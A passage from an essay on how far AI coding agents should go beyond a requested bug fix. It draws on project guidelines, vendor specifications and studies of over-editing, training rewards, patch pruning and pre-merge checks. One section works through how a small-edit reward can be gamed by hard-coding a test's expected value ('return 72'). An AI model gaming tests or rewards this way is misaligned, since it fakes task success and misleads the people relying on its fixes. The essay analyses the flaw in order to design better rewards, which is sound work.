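If he is right, a clean-up that the agent only proposes may never happen. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *B* be the value of the clean-up to the team, *C* the cost to other people if the agent makes it now, and *D* the cost if somebody makes it separately at a better time. If *p* is the chance that somebody carries out the proposal, then proposing is better than acting when:

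```
p * (B - D) > B - C
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clean-up would save the team 60 minutes over the next year, but would take up 40 minutes of colleagues' time if the agent did it now, or 10 minutes if it were done later. Doing it now gains 20 minutes. Proposing it for later gains 50 minutes if somebody follows it up, so proposing is better if the chance of that is above 40%. If hardly anyone is editing the file and doing it now would take up only 15 minutes, the chance has to be above 90%. Fowler's case for cleaning up immediately is therefore strongest in files that few people are editing and in teams that tend to forget proposals.

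Fowler accepts that refactoring makes branches harder to merge, especially if they live longer than a couple of days. He concludes that teams should be wary of long-lived branches, because they discourage refactoring. In his view, part of the problem is that Ana's rounding isn't on the main branch yet. A team that merges several times a day has less unfinished work for an agent to disturb, so the argument for least change is weaker. But the agent can leave a line alone even though it can't decide how often its team merges.

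Kent Beck, who wrote *Tidy First?*, also favours frequent tidying, but not in the same pull request as a fix. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, he suggests that teams try a week in which each pull request changes either the code's structure or its behaviour, but not both. He expects pull requests to be smaller and structural ones to be approved quickly, and he asks readers to report what happens. If he is right, a separate clean-up has a good chance of being merged.

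Agents probably also make separate clean-ups more likely, because an agent can write one in minutes. A person still has to spend time reviewing it, though, and in Lehmann and colleagues' study, people accepted few of the agents' unprompted suggestions. If an agent ends every task with ten proposals, its users may start to skip them, so it should mention only the one or two that matter most.

Some projects don't want certain clean-ups at all. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Getting the code right*, kernel developers see patches that only fix style as noise. Rullgård (2016), in *Re: Moratorium on coding style patches*, quotes another kernel developer, Alexey Dobriyan, complaining that such patches make `git blame` point to an irrelevant commit. WordPress' *Code Refactoring* tells contributors not to refactor "just because we can", and warns that refactoring can make more important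 patches out of date. If the maintainers would reject a clean-up on its own, the agent has no good reason to include it in a bug fix.

### Who can agree to it

The developer who asks for the fix can't agree to extra changes on Ana's behalf, but the team can agree to them in advance. A project could require everyone to run a formatter before committing, or let anyone rename a local variable in a function they are already changing. If Ana helped write those rules, she has consented to the changes an agent makes by following them.

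A rule that allows unrelated cleanup works best if it says which changes it covers and how large they can be. "Leave the code better than you found it" would permit almost anything. Even a precise rule can't account for what each developer is working on at the moment. A developer, Ana, may be happy with small renames in general but prefer that nobody touch the variable `total` this week because she is editing code that uses it on her branch.

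Some people have the authority to decide for others. If the team's lead asks the agent to rename `total` to `invoice_total`, the lead can also decide that Ben will have to update his branch. But the lead may not know that Ben's branch exists, so the agent should mention it before making the change.

### When small fixes pile up

Least change has a cost that doesn't show up in any single request. Suppose that over a year, five people ask agents to handle missing items, deposits, discounts, tax-exempt customers and rounding. No request takes more than two changed or added lines, but together they produce this:

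```python
def total(items, rate, skip_first=False, exempt=False):
    if items is None:
        return 0
    s = 0
    for i in items[1:] if skip_first else items:
        s += i.price - (i.discount or 0)
    s = s * (1 + (0 if exempt else rate))
    return round(s, 2)
```

None of the five requests needed the code to be restructured, so an agent that considers each request separately would never restructure it. Fowler warns that a code base gradually degrades this way and slows the team down. Agents could speed up this decline, since they make it easy to ask for one more special case.

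Part of the damage here comes from poor fixes, not from keeping them small. The `exempt` option was unnecessary because the caller could pass a rate of 0, and `skip_first` was unnecessary because the caller could leave out the deposit. An agent that looked at the callers first might have left `total` unchanged both times.

That won't always be possible, so the objection still has some force. The agent that handles the fifth request can see the results of the other four in the file, and it should use them to propose something specific, such as moving deposits and exemptions out to the callers as a separate task. If the team ignores every such proposal, its code will get worse. The team should then set aside time for restructuring or write a rule that lets agents do more of it as they go.

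### What projects ask of contributors

Large projects already have rules about mixing changes. Google's *Small CLs* says that developers should usually send refactoring for review in a separate changelist (CL) from a feature or bug fix. For example, a developer shouldn't move and rename a class in the same CL that fixes a bug in it. Reviewers can reject a CL just for being too large, and size depends on the number of files as well as lines. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but too large across 50.

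Google lets developers include small clean-ups, such as fixing a local variable name, in a bug fix. This is more permissive than the argument for least change, probably because its refactoring guidance is mainly about making changes easy to review. Renaming `s` to `subtotal` is easy to review, but it changes line 6, which conflicts with Ana's rounding.

The Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* guide is stricter about mixing changes. It asks developers to address only one problem per patch, and each patch must be justifiable on its own merits. Developers also shouldn't modify code in the same patch that moves it to another file, so that reviewers can see the real changes and tools can follow the code's history.

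However, the kernel documentation calls it natural to fix the style of code while working on it for other reasons. Together, these rules suggest putting the style fix and the bug fix in neighbouring patches of the same series. Changes can be split too finely, though. One developer split the edits to a single file into 500 patches, which made him unpopular on the mailing list.

The Linux kernel project applies the same process to AI tools. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* requires the submitter to review all AI-generated code in a contribution and take full responsibility for it. A developer therefore can't excuse an unrelated reformat by saying the agent did it.

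### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has an example very close to `invoice.py`. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" them, because the user probably wants the code as a whole to work. The same should apply even more to variable names. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

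OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the model should avoid irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches, keep its actions proportionate to the objective and reduce bad surprises. The model has to balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

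The `sum` rewrite is out of proportion, because it replaces five lines to remove four characters. It would also be a bad surprise for Ana. But it is fairly easy to reverse, since a developer can discard the agent's branch or revert the commit before anyone builds on it. Overwriting Ana's uncommitted rounding in a shared working copy would be much harder to undo.

Neither company's guidance fits Ana's position exactly. Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should consider. Ana belongs to the second group, but Anthropic's examples of that group are people in the conversation, such as the other side in a negotiation. Ana isn't in the conversation, so the agent has to find out that she exists before it can consider her interests.

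These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that both companies' models over-edited to some degree.

### Acting, asking or proposing

When a change goes beyond the obvious fix, an agent can make it and report it, ask before editing, or finish the task without it and propose it. Asking is worthwhile when somebody is there to answer and the answer would affect what the agent does next. An agent running overnight should usually propose the change.

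| Case | The requested work | Other clean-ups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one developer uses the repository | act | act if small, ask if large |
| A colleague has an open branch on the file | act | propose for after the merge |
| No safe fix without restructuring | act if the restructuring is contained, otherwise ask | propose |
| Explicit request to modernize a module | ask about scope and timing, then act | propose |

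Most of the argument for least change doesn't apply in a repository with only one developer, because there are no colleagues to disturb and the developer can consent for everyone affected. The agent can rename `s` while it fixes the loop, preferably in a separate commit that the developer can drop. It should still ask before reformatting the whole file, because the developer may have other agents working in separate worktrees, whose edits can cause the same conflicts as colleagues' edits.

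If Ana has an open branch that changes `invoice.py`, the agent should still fix the loop, because the invoices are wrong. It can first test whether its fix conflicts with her work:

```
git merge-tree --write-tree HEAD origin/ana-rounding
```

This tries the merge without changing any files in the working copy, and reports conflicts. The one-line fix causes none. If even the smallest correct fix conflicted, the agent should still make it and name Ana's branch in the pull request, so that the two developers can decide who merges first. It should propose postponing the change to clearer names until Ana has merged.

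Sometimes the smallest edit isn't safe. Suppose `total` is 300 lines long and also emails the invoice to the customer, so nobody can test a fix without sending an email. Moving the calculation into its own function makes the fix testable, and Fowler recommends this kind of preparatory refactoring. The agent should be able to name a specific risk that the restructuring removes, such as tests emailing customers, and not just say that the code would be easier to read.

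Restructuring untested code is risky too. The agent can limit the risk by moving the calculation unchanged in one commit, adding a test that shows the bug in the next, and fixing the bug in a third. It should ask first if the restructuring affects other files or somebody's open work, but otherwise it can go ahead. If customers are being overcharged in the meantime, it may be better to make a small fix today and restructure next week.

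When an agent is asked to modernize `invoice.py`, most changes that would otherwise be unrelated become part of the task. The agent still needs to find out whether it may rename public functions, which conventions to adopt if the project has no style guide, and whether the work should wait for Ana and Ben. It should ask these questions in one message, list the open branches it found, and start once it has an answer.

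The resulting pull request may be large. A guide from Google notes that changing the type of a public method's argument can require edits to dozens of files, but that even a large pull request can stay focused on one thing. The agent could put reformatting, renames and restructuring in separate pull requests. The kernel project expects anyone who changes an internal interface to fix all the kernel code that the change breaks, and warns that many of those fixes are likely to conflict with other people's work. If possible, the change should also make the compiler reject calls that still use the old interface.

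The request to modernize doesn't cover changes to what the program does. If the agent is restructuring `total` and finds that the code charges tax on gift cards, it should report that and leave the behaviour as it is. The company may have a reason for the charge, and a reviewer who expects only structural changes could easily miss a new tax rule.

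## Instructions, training and checks that reduce unrelated changes

A team can try to stop an agent from changing unrelated parts of `invoice.py` by asking for small edits in the prompt, using a model trained to make them, removing extra changes once the agent has finished, or checking the diff before anyone merges it. Researchers have tested the first three methods, mostly on small bugs and benchmark issues, but what has been written about checking diffs is mainly advice.

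### Asking for a small change

When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them.

The instruction helped models fix more bugs, probably because a model that leaves working code alone has fewer chances to break it. Zhu and colleagues think that models normally behave as if the user wanted the most robust function possible, and that the instruction corrects this.

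The instruction doesn't make up for the differences between models. It nearly halved the excess for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, from 0.299 to 0.159, but 0.159 is still about twice Claude Opus 4.7's score without it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings with one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
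| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a budget of three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The pass rates are too close to rank the wordings. The three-line budget produced the smallest edits, but it suits this benchmark unusually well because none of the planted bugs needs a change to more than two lines. The same budget may lead to an incomplete fix for an ordinary bug.

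### Why instructions may help less in a repository

Luo and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion from their 28 systems. On average, systems explicitly instructed to keep patches small made 209% more changes than developers, compared with 191% more for systems with no such instruction and 50% more for those given only a hint.

Because the systems also differ in their models and harnesses, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding the instruction. Some developers may have added it because their system wrote large patches. Goel and colleagues planned a controlled trial of such an instruction on whole repositories but didn't run it.

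There are still good reasons to expect a smaller effect. Most of the extra lines that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified were new tests and documentation, which an agent can add while keeping all of the original code. Agents also work in many steps. In Luo and colleagues' data, systems that repeatedly revised their patches made 406% more changes than developers, compared with 96% more for the others. Each failed test gives an agent a reason to add something, and by then the instruction may be far back in the prompt.

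Instructions to keep edits small don't always work on single functions either. When Zhong and colleagues asked their models for the smallest possible edit, the edits didn't consistently get smaller, though most of the models were small.

Many teams put standing instructions in a file that the harness adds to the prompt, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. For the invoice project, it might contain:

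```
When fixing a bug, change only the lines that the fix needs.
Don't rename, reformat or reorganize other code.
If a clean-up seems worthwhile, suggest it in your final message.
```

None of these studies tested such a file. Unlike a sentence in the request, an instruction in the file applies to every task and competes with the other instructions there. A team could measure the file's effect by giving an agent the same twenty old bug reports with and without it, and comparing the diffs.

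### Training on small edits

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal repairs. They planted 14 kinds of bug in 4,141 programs and compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the known smallest fix.
- Filtered fine-tuning trained it on the smallest of its own working repairs.
- Preference training showed it pairs of its own working repairs and taught it to prefer the smaller one.
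- Reinforcement learning had it write 16 repairs for each program, scored them, and made the higher-scoring kinds more likely.

They then tested the models on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds, such as `break` in place of `continue`. The last column is a general coding test, LiveCodeBench, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%:

| Method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding |
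| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning looks excellent on the kinds of bugs it was trained on, but not on new ones. Every answer in its training data reversed one of 14 known kinds of mistake, so the model could do well by learning to recognize and reverse those. On new kinds of bugs, 54% of its repairs failed. Its average for excess changes on those bugs looks perfect only because it leaves out the failed repairs.

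With reinforcement learning, the model never had to copy a given answer. It kept its own way of looking for bugs and learned to favour smaller repairs among those that worked. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues getting nearly the same improvement by training only a small set of added weights, which suggests that the model was learning a preference rather than a new skill.

The preference for smaller edits carried over to real bugs in Java, a language that wasn't in the training data. The 4-billion-parameter model edited 35.3 tokens, down from 51.9, and its pass rate barely changed. But that rate was only about 7%, which is far too low for a useful agent.

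*PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that supervised fine-tuning can work if it encourages the model to keep tokens from the original code. Models trained this way passed more tests than models given standard fine-tuning in all six comparisons, by up to 65.6%, and reduced the edit distance by up to 32.6%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with this method fixed 10.1% of real Java bugs, compared with 8.3% for prompting alone, and its edits were little more than half the size.

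### What the reward pays for

Zhu and colleagues' reward for reinforcement learning is short:

```
repair passes the tests:   reward = 0.1 - excess
repair fails:              reward = -0.2
```

Here is what it would pay for some repairs to `invoice.py`, worked out by hand. Suppose that the only test is the invoice that should come to 72:

| Repair | Passes? | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove `[1:]` | yes | 0.10 |
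| Remove `[1:]`, delete a comment, switch to two-space indentation | yes | 0.10 |
| Rewrite the function with `sum` | yes | −0.51 |
| Leave the bug in place | no | −0.20 |
| Change `return s` to `return 72` | yes | 0.21 |

The rewrite works but scores lower than doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that this applies to any repair with an excess above 0.3. It didn't cause an obvious problem in their experiment, where a small fix always existed.

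The second row shows that formatting churn doesn't affect the reward, because the distance ignores layout and comments. The last row shows a way to game the reward. Returning 72 for every invoice changes one token, whereas the real fix deletes four, so the fake fix gets twice the reward. More tests would rule out this trick, but the reward would still favour any shortcut that the tests miss.

A reward for small edits could also discourage changes that the task needs. If the same bug occurs in two functions and the tests cover only one, the model gets a higher reward for fixing only that one. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by subtracting the size of the known fix. For most real issues, nobody knows the smallest fix, and penalizing every changed line would also penalize new tests and updated callers. A model trained that way might keep adding special cases like `skip_first` to `total`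 when restructuring would be better.

Other researchers have built the reward differently. CROCODIL, Zhong and colleagues' training method, multiplies a score for similarity to the original code by a score for building and passing the tests. A tiny edit that doesn't work therefore earns little. The similarity score starts from this measure of the edit:

```
size = (characters changed + 1) * (lines changed + 1)
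```

The measure counts both, so a model can't hide a large change by packing it into one long line. The training halved the size of Olmo3 7B's edits to every model's code, and Olmo3 7B's success rate rose on every model's code except its own. It also stopped renaming `tmp_dir` to `td`. But the measure ignores comments and layout, so this reward probably doesn't discourage formatting changes either.

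*AiXapply* (2026) comes closest to what Ana needs. It trains small models to merge a proposed edit into a complete file, and its reward scores a mistake outside the target region lower than an imperfect edit inside it. This matters to Ana because a damaged line elsewhere in `invoice.py` could be one she is working on. The reward requires a known target region, which a model has when it merges somebody else's edit, but an agent looking for a bug doesn't have one.

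*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also rewards precise repairs. When Luo and colleagues tested it on issues in whole repositories, it solved fewer than any of the four larger systems they compared it with. That isn't strong evidence against rewarding small edits, because PRepair is a small model trained on single functions and had to write each patch from scratch.

### Removing extra changes afterwards

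An agent can also clean up its patch after finishing the work. Goel and colleagues tried several clean-up methods on SWE-bench Verified, none of which used the benchmark's own tests for each issue.

In a self-audit, the model sees its finished diff, has to justify every hunk and drops those it can't justify. In test-based pruning, a program undoes one block at a time and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still pass. They judged the results by their stricter standard, which also compares behaviour with the developer's version:

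| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks removed | Patches that still worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only what both methods would remove | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

More than half of the changes that pruning removed were needed. Suppose a developer asks for two changes to `total`, fixing the loop and rounding the result, and the only test checks that the result is 72. That test still passes without the rounding, so the program removes the rounding even though the developer asked for it.

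The 89.1% success rate also overstates how safe pruning is. Of the 2,495 patches that Goel and colleagues could prune, 1,468 had a single block of code, which the program never removes. Pruning broke about a quarter of the other 1,027. A self-audit seems the better default, though it misses nearly two thirds of the unneeded code.

Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass is hardly worth doing. It raised average necessity precision only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code was already in the patch by then. None of these methods helps with the `sum` rewrite, where the fix and the tidying are in the same block.

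RefUntangle, a tool by Tian and colleagues, uses a language model to judge whether each refactoring in a patch is necessary for the issue and whether it is safe. Depending on the model, 34% or 41% of refactorings were neither, and only about a third were both. It makes sense to judge the two separately because an unsafe refactoring that the fix depends on has to be repaired, not removed. Tian and colleagues report that more patches compiled and more were correct with the tool. However, the percentages depend on how reliably the language models judged the refactorings.

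### A second model that shortens the patch

Luo and colleagues built a tool, RECAP, that uses a separate model trained to rewrite a finished patch as a smaller one. To make training examples, they had another model inflate developers' short patches with needless helpers, rewritten functions, whitespace changes, renames and reordered imports. RECAP's model then learned to recover the short versions. Some examples were already concise and had to stay unchanged, so that it wouldn't learn to shorten everything.

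Patches from four existing systems made, on average, 242% more changes than the developers' patches, and RECAP reduced this excess to 4%. With RECAP, the patches solved at least as many issues as before in almost every setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was simply asked to shorten the same patches, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer issues.

RECAP is unusual because its training examples include formatting churn, which most other methods don't address. But the total doesn't separate the churn it removed from other extra lines. Some of the removed lines were probably tests, which count as extra lines here and which Goel and colleagues found useful.

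RECAP can also test each shortened patch and return the original if the tests fail. With this safeguard, patches contained 19% more changes than developers' patches, and each system solved between 23 and 42 more issues. These results depend on using the benchmark's tests to choose between the two versions. A developer fixing a new bug often has no such tests, so the gain would probably be smaller.

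### Checks before the merge

Checks on a finished diff don't depend on how the agent wrote it. Four such checks are worth considering, although none of the studies above tested them in a team's normal work.

**Separate commits.** The agent can put formatting in one commit and changes to behaviour in another. A program can then verify the formatting commit, called `F` here:

```
git switch --detach F^    # the commit before the reformat
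ruff format .
git diff F                # should print nothing
```

Any output means `F` contains something besides the formatter's work, or that the agent used a different version or settings. The agent should separate the changes as it makes them, because splitting a finished patch is risky. When Luo and colleagues used Atomizer, a tool for untangling commits, to extract the fixes from SWE-agent's patches, the number of solved issues fell from 333 to 116. The extracted fixes often lacked code they needed.

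**Limits on files and lines.** A script can count changed files and lines with `git diff --numstat` and ask for a person's approval above some limit. Such a limit would have caught the 16,881-line answer to a three-line request, but it is much less useful for ordinary patches. Goel and colleagues tested whether the size of a block of changes predicts that it lies outside every function the developer changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, size scored 0.478, while undoing the block and running the tests scored 0.718.

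A strict line limit could also lead agents to leave out tests or cram code into fewer lines. It is better to exclude new test files from the count and to review patches that exceed the limit rather than reject them automatically. A list of files the agent is expected to change may be more informative than a line count.

**Formatting checks on changed lines.** An automated check that covers only the changed lines lets an agent fix one line of an old file without reformatting the rest. A second check can look for layout changes that the agent didn't need to make. For a version of `invoice.py` with the fix and two-space indentation, Git reports:

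```
git diff --numstat main...HEAD       # 5  5  invoice.py
git diff -w --numstat main...HEAD    # 1  1  invoice.py
```

The first command counts five added and five removed lines, and the second ignores whitespace and counts one of each. A large gap between the counts suggests that most of the diff is indentation. Wrapping a loop in an `if` also creates a gap, so the check should produce a warning rather than a failure.

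**Open pull requests on the same files.** GitHub's command-line tool can list the ones that change `invoice.py`:

```
gh pr list --limit 200 --json number,title,files --jq \
  '.[] | select(any(.files[]; .path == "invoice.py")) | "\(.number) \(.title)"'
```

Before the agent starts, this finds Ana's work only if she has already opened a pull request. A file that many people edit will often appear in the list even when the edits don't overlap, so a trial merge with `git merge-tree` is a useful next step. The team should repeat both commands before merging, because Ana may have opened her pull request while the agent was working.
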